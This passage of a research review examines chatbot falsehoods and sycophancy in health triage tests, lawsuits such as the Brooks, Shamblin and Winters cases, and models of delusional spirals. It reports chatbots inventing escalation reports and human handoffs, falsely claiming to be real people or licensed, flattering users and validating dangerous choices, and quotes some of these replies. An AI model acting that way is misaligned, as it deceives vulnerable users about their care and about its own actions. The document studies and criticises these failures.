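OpenAI disputed the study, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company mainly argued that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required one recommendation from one message. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that performance is unlikely to be better in ordinary use, because real patients give less complete information than the test cases did.

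*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of format on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not on ChatGPT Health itself. Given the original cases and instructions, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same reworded messages with a single letter.

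Many of the free-text answers scored as errors were less alarming than the score makes them seem. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring treated this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample thought the same-day advice was appropriate, and disagreed that the asthma cases clearly required the emergency department.

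OpenAI is therefore right that the format affects the result. But free-text answers scored worse than single letters, so the replication doesn't show that the product is safer in ordinary use. None of the formats let the patient reply, which is what OpenAI's objection is about.

Two other tests found lower rates. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on respiratory questions.

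| Models tested | Type of emergency | Share under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Asthma and ketoacidosis | 52% |
| Six other models, original format | Same four cases | 17% |
| Six other models, free text | Same four cases, reworded | 50% |
| Six other models, single letter | Same four cases, reworded | 21% |
| Fifteen chatbots | Psychiatric | 5.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk respiratory | 8% |
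| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk respiratory | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk respiratory | 22% |

The chatbots in the psychiatric test missed 23 of 415 emergencies, recommending care within 24 to 48 hours each time. They often identified that the patient was getting much worse, but chose the less urgent level of care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases and in about 96% of all their answers, so a user couldn't have used these ratings to identify the dangerous answers.

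These messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for a decision, but real users leave things out. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which volunteers consulted chatbots about invented medical scenarios. One volunteer described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency department. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and the chatbot suggested taking a painkiller and staying at home. Volunteers with a chatbot chose the right next step only 43% of the time, no better than a control group who used their usual sources.

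### Health information in search summaries

People also read AI-written medical information in Google's AI Overviews. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited source didn't support one claim in nine. The analysis wasn't limited to health, and an unsupported claim may still be true.

A Guardian investigation found false health claims, including wrong dietary advice for people with pancreatic cancer, misleading interpretations of liver tests and false information about cancer screening for women (The Express Tribune, 2026). People searching on such subjects usually don't state a belief, so hallucination is a more likely explanation than sycophancy.

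Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children, partly because the features mishandled questions about mental health crises (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google replied that the searches were narrow, ambiguous and contrived (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*).

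### The Winters case

Tests can't show what happens to a real person who follows false advice, but some lawsuits and one medical case report offer evidence. Each raises the questions of whether the statement was false, whether the user's wishes shaped it, and whether a correct answer would have changed what happened.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, quotes extensively from his ChatGPT conversations with GPT-4o. His lawyers chose the quotations, and the account that follows is their allegation.

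Winters had lived for years with bowel and pelvic problems that several doctors had largely dismissed. In October 2024 ChatGPT still told him to consult a healthcare provider, but it did so less often as he used it more. On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to stop mid-sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him and told him he appeared stable.

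ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It approved of his staying in a recliner and told him that his condition would be serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes.

Winters told ChatGPT about a worrying tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on the morning of 13 July, he rang 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived, but needed help with walking, eating and dressing for several weeks.

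The diagnosis was probably false. The complaint quotes a hospital doctor who wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia", and another who thought it less likely. The threshold of 8 to 10 episodes looks invented, and the complaint identifies no medical source for it. The complaint treats the groin tenderness as the start of the embolism, which is plausible because such clots usually form in the legs or pelvis. Whatever the cause, ChatGPT could not have known whether the tenderness was harmless in a man who had barely moved for weeks.

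Alongside these medical claims, ChatGPT allegedly flattered Winters and appealed to his faith. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It told him that he would stand again because he had been "faithful in the recliner", and that "even Jesus needed a garden" to withdraw to.

The false medical claims could have harmed him on their own. A frightened man could reasonably have stayed at home after ChatGPT told him flatly that he had dysautonomia, that he was far from the danger threshold and that the tenderness was nothing to worry about. The religious language would probably have done little harm without the false claims. A reference to God's care might even have helped him to seek an examination if ChatGPT had told him that he might have a clot and needed one.

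ChatGPT's praise for avoiding the hospital is harder to classify, because praise alone might have encouraged him to stay at home. But the same reply called his approach "physiologically sound", which was a medical claim. The flattery and appeals to faith may explain why he followed the advice for five weeks despite his own doubts and the concerns of people around him. We can't tell from the complaint whether he would have done the same if ChatGPT had been blunt and secular.

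It is also unclear how far his wishes shaped the false claims. He repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was certain that he didn't need medical help, and according to the complaint, he said he wanted it, so the reassurance went against his stated wish. But after the embolism, he wrote that his wife was "going to make me go" to a rehabilitation programme, which suggests reluctance, and ChatGPT sided with him. Asking the same questions neutrally now would do little to settle the matter, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, and its replies drew on months of stored information about him.

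His doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he had moved so little, which would make the recliner advice a likely cause. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, some clots formed before the advice, and the false diagnosis did harm by delaying treatment. Winters takes this second view in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, describing six weeks of embolism symptoms that ChatGPT attributed to something else.

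In either case, advice to see a doctor in early June might have led to a scan that found the clots. It might also have made no difference, since the staff who examined him on 8 June found him stable. He was also often too dizzy to move much, whatever anyone advised. A correct answer about his groin could have got him to hospital at most a few hours sooner.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. That statement is about how people should use the product and doesn't address whether the advice at issue in the lawsuit was false.

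### Other cases

The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued OpenAI in May 2026, a year after he died of an overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began suggesting substances and amounts after a model update in 2024. On the night he died, he told ChatGPT that he felt sick and asked whether taking another drug would help. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* recounts the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT warned him the mixture could be risky but not that it could kill him. It allegedly still gave him amounts to take and never urged him to get medical help.

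Nelson's mother says that ChatGPT gave him false information. In the public account of that night, however, the clearest faults are dangerous instructions and an omission, since the warning was true but incomplete. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT tailored its suggestions to the experience he wanted, so his wishes probably shaped the earlier advice. His last question was about relieving nausea, and a correct answer would have told him that his life was in danger and that he should call for help. Such an answer might have saved him, but the reports don't establish whether he could still have acted on it or whether treatment would have come in time.

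OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that the chatbot was no substitute for medical or mental health care.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, also sued OpenAI. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026) reports that he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he decided to disregard his doctor. Since he had already made that decision, the reassurance looks more like validation than an unprompted falsehood. The timing is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused his problems, because someone who is becoming unwell may turn to a chatbot more often. Without his medical records,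 we cannot tell whether the advice was wrong or whether different advice would have kept him well.

In another lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. ChatGPT gave her false information if the schedule was medically wrong, but if it was a standard schedule and she should never have reduced the drug without supervision, the main fault was the missing warning. The allegation alone doesn't show which was the case, or whether she had already decided to reduce the drug.

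The medical case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and tests confirmed that it had poisoned him. He recovered with treatment.

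The poisoning is well established, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. That answer is correct for some chemical uses but dangerous as dietary advice. If the man received a similar answer, his wish to avoid chloride may have shaped his question, but the chatbot's main fault was failing to warn him that bromide is poisonous. A warning would probably have stopped him, since he was trying to improve his health.

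### How many people a chatbot helps or harms

A person who goes to hospital because of a chatbot's advice has no reason to sue. Riddle reports that doctors who study AI can point to times when it gave lifesaving advice. One of them, Robert Wachter, encourages patients to use it because the advice is "substantially better than nothing". Another, Adam Rodman, sees value in using it before or after an appointment but discourages people from using it to triage emergencies. These expert opinions don't show how often a chatbot's advice helps or harms people.

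The triage tests offer indirect evidence that chatbots prompt people to seek care. In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 wrong ratings were too urgent. ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that needed only rest at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. Overly urgent advice wastes appointments, but it could also lead someone to get care for a serious symptom they would have ignored.

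Suppose that a share q of people in an emergency would stay at home without a chatbot, that the chatbot under-rates a share u of emergencies, and that everyone follows its advice. The chatbot then leads q × (1 − u) of people to seek care when they would have stayed at home, and keeps u × (1 − q) at home when they would have sought care. The benefit outweighs the harm when q is greater than u. If q is 20% and u is 5.5%, the chatbot leads about 19% to seek care and keeps about 4% at home. If u is 52% instead, it leads about 10% to seek care and keeps about 42% at home.

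Nobody knows q for chatbot users, and people don't always follow advice. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot errs equally often with people who would have gone to hospital and people who would have stayed at home. Sycophancy would make it err more with people who hope to stay at home, so it would fail to send the people it could have helped most to hospital. A false answer to a neutral question can also keep someone at home who was ready to go.

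Lawsuits can't show how common this harm is. A case becomes public only if someone notices the harm, connects it to a chatbot and finds a lawyer or a doctor willing to write about it. Having only a handful of public cases, when so many people ask ChatGPT about health every week, therefore doesn't show that the harm is rare. Lawyers also tend to choose cases with severe injuries and striking transcripts. The Winters and Nelson suits involve two of the same legal organisations.

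Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that nobody outside the companies can measure the harm, because only the platforms have a record of it and users have no way to report it. Hospitals could collect some of the missing data by asking emergency patients whether they consulted a chatbot and what it told them. This would identify both people who came because of its advice and people who delayed because of it, but would miss anyone who never reached a hospital.

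## False claims about what the chatbot is and can do

Chatbots also make false statements about themselves. A chatbot may tell a user that it has alerted a human, that it is a licensed therapist or that it is a real person. Users have trouble catching these errors because they assume that a chatbot's description of itself is correct, and often they have nobody else to ask.

### Why models misdescribe themselves

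A language model can't inspect the product it runs in. Most of its training text is older than the product, so that text contains little about the product's features and may describe an earlier version or another company's chatbot. Developers can supply some of the missing information in post-training, or in hidden instructions given to the model with each conversation. Those instructions usually list the tools the model can use, such as web search, but they may not mention the systems around it. If separate software scans conversations for signs of danger, the model doesn't receive the results unless someone has arranged for that.

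Without this information, the model produces whatever usually comes next in similar text. When an upset customer writes "This needs to be reported", a support worker typically answers "I've escalated this to our team", and usually the worker has. A model can produce the same sentence with no means of escalating anything. To send a real report, it would have to output a command that other software carries out, and the sentence "I have reported this" is not such a command.

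A model's description of itself can also change with its training and with the conversation. The lawsuit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate who died by suicide in July 2025, quotes almost two years of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including two different descriptions of itself that it gave without examining itself. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026), when he asked in November 2023 how it was going, it replied that it was just a computer program without feelings. In June 2025, after he wrote about being depressed, it told him it was glad he was still here and that this didn't come from "some ai script".

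### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented false claim of this kind comes from the chatbot conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his late forties who had founded a recruiting business and had no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole exchange of more than a million words and published his analysis in October 2025. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long extracts from it.

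In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Over the next three weeks or so, it persuaded him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* in Brooks's lawsuit says that he spent more than 300 hours on the conversations and warned the US National Security Agency and other bodies in emails that ChatGPT helped draft. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether it was stuck in "some role playing loop", it said that it wasn't and that his code would work outside the chat.

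Such assurances are weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot insists it is right in 99% of the cases where it is right and 90% of the cases where it is wrong. Someone who was 50% sure it was right should then be only 52% sure. Asking again adds even less, because each new answer builds on the earlier ones. Brooks stopped believing in the discoveries after he described them to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

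Brooks then tried to protect other users by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI had to hear about this immediately. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it replied that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and ChatGPT said the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The complaint also quotes ChatGPT's reply when he demanded proof. The reply listed the headings of the supposed report, including psychological harm and false technical validation.

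ChatGPT had invented the report. It couldn't start a human review or access the systems that might have flagged the conversation automatically, as Futurism explained in its coverage of Adler's work. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew of no such function, but he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that ChatGPT's claims made him wonder whether the company had added one. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it hadn't.

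Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself rather than rely on ChatGPT's promise. He described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a personal reply on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. When he objected, he received a general message about hallucination. According to the complaint, a support agent acknowledged that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed a critical failure in the company's safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

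Sycophancy was a large part of the case. Adler analyzed one conversation, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for over-validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. But the classifiers measured how ChatGPT treated Brooks, not whether its statements were true, so their results can't establish why it invented the report.

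The complaint also relies on ChatGPT's statement, after Brooks confronted it, that "I reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". It treats this and similar replies as a sign that both the product and OpenAI were aware of what was happening to him. The replies are weak evidence of that, because a confession was the likely response once Brooks had accused the chatbot, just as a promise to escalate was the likely response when he asked for a report. The logs show what ChatGPT did, but its explanation of why it did so is no more reliable than its account of the flags.

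### Waiting for help that nobody has called

A person who believes a chatbot's false claim that it has contacted a counsellor may stop looking for help. They would discover that a helpline number was dead when they called it, but at first they can't tell that no counsellor is coming. They may also tell a worried friend that somebody is already dealing with it.

According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc.*, a lawsuit over Joshua Enneking's suicide in August 2025 alleges that ChatGPT had told him that if he gave it detailed plans for an imminent suicide, the chat would be escalated so that police could intervene. The lawsuit alleges that he spent hours giving it those details on the day he died, and no one came. His family's lawyers call this a cry for help, made in the way ChatGPT had told him would work.

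This is the plaintiffs' account, and it doesn't quote ChatGPT's original statement or the question that led to it. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT affirmed his suicidal feelings and gave him dangerous information, so the false claim about escalation wasn't the only possible cause of harm. If their account is right, though, the claim could have been harmful even without any flattery. A correct answer would have told him that nobody was watching and that he needed to contact someone himself.

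Adler describes another distressed user, who died in April 2025. He had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, which it also had no way to do.

### The handoff message in the Shamblin case

In early July 2025, Zane Shamblin wrote to ChatGPT about giving himself permission not to exist. It answered, "i'm letting a human take over from here", described this person as trained to support him, and told him to "hang tight". *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera based on the chat logs, says that when Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT replied, "nah, man – i can't do that myself", and added that the message popped up automatically when things got heavy. The complaint says that it then encouraged him to keep talking to it.

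ChatGPT sent the message again on the night he died, near the end of a conversation of more than four hours. According to CNN's review, it repeatedly encouraged him during that conversation. In the last 17 minutes, he sent versions of the same farewell at least eight times. According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered the first two with encouragement, the next five with the promise of a human, and the last with encouragement again. Only one of the five promises included the number for the 988 crisis line, and no human joined the conversation.

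By then Shamblin had reason to think the promise was empty, since ChatGPT had told him so three weeks earlier, so it may not have kept him waiting. But a false handoff can also do harm by leading a user to ignore a real one. If a human had joined the conversation during those 17 minutes, they might have been able to help him, although nobody can know whether that would have saved his life. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the details. It also said that an October 2025 update had made ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people to real-world support.

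It isn't clear whether the model generated the handoff message or OpenAI's software inserted prewritten text. The complaint calls it a "broken pop-up message", and its repetition on the last night fits that description. ChatGPT's own explanation does too, but it is weak evidence, since the model may have had no information about where the message came from.

Other details suggest that the model generated it. The July message addressed Shamblin by name and was mostly in lower case, like the rest of the chat. A fixed text would normally include the crisis line every time or never. The repetition could be explained by Shamblin sending almost the same words each time, since a model tends to answer similar messages similarly. A third possibility is that the model learned the wording from training examples that showed a handoff as the right response to a crisis, then used it in a product that had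 no handoff.

The remedy depends on where the message came from. If an employee wrote it, the company could fix it in an afternoon by changing the words, or more slowly by hiring people to take over. If the model generated it, there is no stored sentence to edit, so the company would have to retrain the model or check each reply for promises of things the product can't do. If the wording came from training examples, the company would need to find and correct them, and new instructions alone might not stop the model from repeating it. OpenAI's server logs should show whether the text came from the model.

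The origin of the message may also matter in court. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists the false handoff among the design choices behind the family's claim that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged suicide. A message that employees wrote and approved would fit that claim more easily than one nobody at the company had seen. According to Tech Justice Law, the Shamblin and Enneking cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California. The allegations remain unproven.

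### Claims to be a real person or a professional

Thongbue Wongbandue, a man in his seventies, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. According to Wikipedia's summary of the case, which Reuters reported in August 2025, the chatbot repeatedly told him she was real, gave him an address and told him to visit. He fell and injured his head and neck while running to catch a train in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and died on 28 March 2025 after three days on life support.

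The fall was an accident. Someone who knew that Billie was software might also have fallen while running for a train, but would have had no reason to make this trip. Two false statements were enough to send the man who fell: that Billie was a real woman and that she could be found at that address. Flattery may have made him want to go, but he could act on that wish only because he had an address.

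False credentials make a chatbot's other statements more believable. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that user-made therapist characters on Instagram claimed to be licensed and invented licence numbers when asked for proof. Someone who believes such a claim may accept advice about medication that they would otherwise check, or decide that they don't need to see a human therapist. Users can often check a licence number, since licensing boards usually publish registers, but few people in acute distress are likely to do so. Some laws now restrict such claims, as a later section explains.

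A chatbot can also claim that it can make legally binding agreements. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It allegedly signed electronically and told her the signature was binding under a federal law. She wasn't in a mental health crisis, but her case shows the limits of asking a chatbot to guarantee its own answers, since the signature was only generated text and didn't make later answers accurate.

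### Hallucination, sycophancy, role-play or lie

Calling these claims hallucinations doesn't identify their cause. If the cause is missing information, giving the model accurate instructions about the product's abilities, such as that it can't contact anyone, should help.

Sycophancy plausibly helps explain the invented report in Brooks's case and the signed contract, because both users had asked for what ChatGPT claimed to provide. A tester could check by opening a new conversation and asking neutrally, "Can you report a chat to OpenAI?" If the model said no there but yes to a distressed user who demanded a report, accurate instructions might not be enough, and the model would also need training to give people unwelcome answers. The handoff message to Shamblin is harder to explain as sycophancy, because he hadn't asked for a human and ChatGPT withdrew the offer when he asked about it.

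Role-play explains Billie's claims better than missing information does. Meta designed the persona, and a character in a romance would naturally say that she was real, so the fault is largely in the design. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to drop the character when a user sincerely asks what it is or makes plans based on the fiction. This depends on the chatbot answering such questions truthfully, but when Brooks asked a chatbot directly about role-play, it gave a false denial.

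Nolan writes that the bot "was lying" to Brooks, and both complaints use similar language. Lying would mean that the model had the truth available and said something else in order to mislead, and the evidence for this is thin. ChatGPT's quick admission to Shamblin shows that it could produce the right answer when asked, but not that anything in the model marked the promise as false when it was made. Researchers would need to look for such a signal inside the network, because a transcript alone can't show it. If an employee wrote the handoff message, the question would instead be whether the people at the company who approved it knew that no human would take over.

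### Measuring how often it happens

The known cases are weak evidence of how often current chatbots overstate their abilities. Brooks, Shamblin and Enneking all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. So did most of the users in a study of chat logs that Futurism describes (see the next section). General hallucination rates, such as those of Ni and colleagues, may not include claims like "I've alerted a counsellor", which isn't clearly a clinical error or an invented resource.

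A chatbot's false claims to have taken action should be easier to measure than bad medical advice, because graders don't need to agree on what good care looks like. A tester could give a chatbot a known set of tools, have simulated users in distress ask it to get help, and check every action it claims against the software's record. The test would need to include long conversations and users who ask for proof, since Brooks received the most detailed false claims when he pressed for proof.

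A test for such claims would also need to be large. If 300 test conversations produced no false claim of having called for help, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A 1% rate among the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, by OpenAI's 2025 estimate, would mean 12,000 people a week wrongly told that help was coming.

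## How false statements and validation combine in long conversations

A delusional spiral develops over many messages, so a single wrong answer or compliment rarely explains it. A chatbot can invent reasons for a belief, and its tendency to validate the user can affect which reasons it invents. Researchers have studied this combination using a mathematical model and the chat logs of people who came to harm.

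### A model of a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts undecided, at 50%, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, so careless reasoning can't be the cause if she ends up deluded.

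In the simulation, vaccines are safe. In each round of the conversation, the user states an opinion, saying "safe" with a probability equal to her current belief that they are. The chatbot then collects two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines, each of which has a 0.6 probability of indicating that vaccines are safe. It reports one of them or makes something up, and the user updates her belief as if the report were honest.

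The researchers call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The table shows how often these spirals occur with each of the four kinds of chatbot they compared, when the chatbot behaves as described in every round.

| Chatbot | What it reports | Rate of spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | One of the two pieces of evidence, picked at random | Under 1% |
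| Facts-only sycophantic | The true piece of evidence that best suits her stated opinion | At most 15% |
| Hallucinating | A random claim, whatever the evidence or her opinion | About 23% |
| Sycophantic | Whatever best suits her stated opinion, true or invented | 50% |

The 50% comes from the simulations. The other three figures come from a separate random-walk calculation with the same settings. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% once she has received 12 more misleading reports than correct ones.

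Chandra and colleagues also tested chatbots that were sycophantic in only some rounds and impartial in the others, with 10,000 conversations for each setting. Spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot even when only one round in ten was sycophantic. Random hallucination also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than sycophancy did at the same rate. When a sycophantic chatbot strengthens a false belief, the user becomes more likely to voice it, which leads to more false support. Random hallucinations don't create this feedback loop because they don't depend on the user's opinion.

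The researchers found that a chatbot limited to facts can still convince a user of something false through a long series of choices about which facts to share. For example, given one headline about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and another about a child's severe allergic reaction, it shows a worried user the second. They conclude that reducing hallucination isn't enough and that developers should tackle sycophancy directly.

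That conclusion is sound but incomplete, because the same results also give a reason to take hallucination seriously. The sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts caused fewer spirals overall than either of the chatbots that made things up, including the one that ignored the user's opinion. So inventing evidence made sycophancy much more dangerous, and enough random falsehoods were dangerous even without sycophancy. However, no real chatbot answers at random every time, and the 23% figure assumes a user who keeps trusting one that does.

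Spirals became much rarer when the user was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. But if the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial one. Above 50%, it agreed so regularly that she noticed and discounted what it said. A warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts than to one that invented things, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically.

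### What the model assumes

The simulated user considers one question with two possible answers and has one source of information. She can't ask a doctor or a friend, or try a second chatbot, as Allan Brooks eventually did. She chooses which opinion to state at random, weighted by her belief, whereas a deluded person may voice the same view every time. Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily but report that other choices don't change the pattern. The model therefore shows that sycophancy can produce a spiral in a careful reasoner, but it doesn't show how many real spirals sycophancy produces.

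The paper describes its ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist. This seems too strong, because the unwarned user trusts the chatbot completely. Someone who refuses to take a chatbot's word for anything would be less rational in some respects but much safer.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for examples instead of news. In its puzzle, people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. If someone guesses "rising even numbers" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example, the guess seems more likely to be right, although the real rule might be "any rising numbers". This can happen even if the person has no bias towards confirming evidence, because the chatbot has selected an example that fits the guess.

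### Random errors and selected ones

A simpler invented example, not taken from either paper, shows why selection matters so much. Each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability 0.7. If a chatbot replaces 20% of its reports with coin flips, its reports still point to the truth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66% of the time, so the user still moves toward the truth, but more slowly.

Another chatbot never says anything false. It collects three true reports, each with an independent 70% chance of pointing to the right conclusion, and passes on one that supports the user's mistaken belief if there is one. All three point to the right conclusion 34.3% of the time (0.7³), so the chatbot can support the mistaken belief the other 65.7% of the time.

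Random errors tend to cancel over a long conversation, while errors selected to support the user's view add up. Over 20 reports, the coin-flipping chatbot typically gives about 13 that support the truth and 7 that support the error, and the selective one does roughly the reverse. A user who starts undecided, keeps voicing the mistaken view and accepts every report at face value would typically end up with odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the truth with the coin-flipping chatbot, and about 200 to 1 in favour of the error with the selective one.

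The errors cancel only if they are independent, and in real chats they often aren't. A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a false statement can shape everything that follows, and a memory feature can carry it into new conversations. If the coin-flipping chatbot gives 21 independent reports, most of them will support the error only about 6% of the time, compared with 34% if it gives one report and repeats it 20 times. A user who counts each repetition as new evidence will become as confident as if 21 separate sources had agreed.

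Errors also take time to cancel out, and people in an emergency don't have that time. Someone who asks the coin-flipping chatbot one question and acts on the reply has a 34% chance of acting on an error, even if the errors would have averaged out over a month.

### How long a falsehood lasts

Chat logs offer some evidence of this persistence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each such message raises the odds that later ones will do the same, by an amount that fades with time.

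| Influence | Turns until half of one message's effect is gone | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

Mehta and colleagues found that a delusional message from the user had a strong, immediate effect on the chatbot that soon disappeared. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest overall because it lasted and built up. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this effect raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold. They treat sycophancy as the influence that user and chatbot have on each other, and conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to keep delusions going than sycophancy did.

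This complicates the usual account, in which the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever the user has just said. But it doesn't establish that hallucination started the delusions, because a claim the chatbot keeps repeating may have come from the user. The analysis also relies on the order of messages, which can't prove causation. If two parties discuss time travel for fifty messages, the chatbot will probably endorse it many times whether or not each endorsement causes the next. The sample is small, and in a check, human raters judged that about a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled delusional were not. The finding that delusional messages cluster is much more reliable than the estimate of what drives them, and clustering is enough to undermine the idea that errors cancel out.

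### Invented evidence

Praise such as "great idea" shows only that the chatbot approves, whereas an invented test result can seem to the user like evidence that the idea works. The user can repeat the result to a sceptical friend, and may still believe it after deciding that the chatbot is a flatterer.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the same 19 users' logs and summarised what went wrong in each. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. The false explanation seems to have led to the belief, and the flattery then encouraged the user to act on it.

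In another log, a user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality. The chatbot responded with increasingly ungrounded pseudoscience, including a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and chatbot then developed together. Sycophancy or plain obedience may explain why the chatbot offered a theory, but it made up the content rather than taking it from the user.

A chatbot can also explain away a failed test or other contrary evidence. One user tested an idea for finding the factors of a number, and the first run found none. The chatbot replied that this "does not mean your idea is wrong" and that they were still in the first phase of "physical verification". It thus presented a result that might have ended the user's belief as a step toward proving it. In a different log, a user shared articles and other people's accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The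 chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

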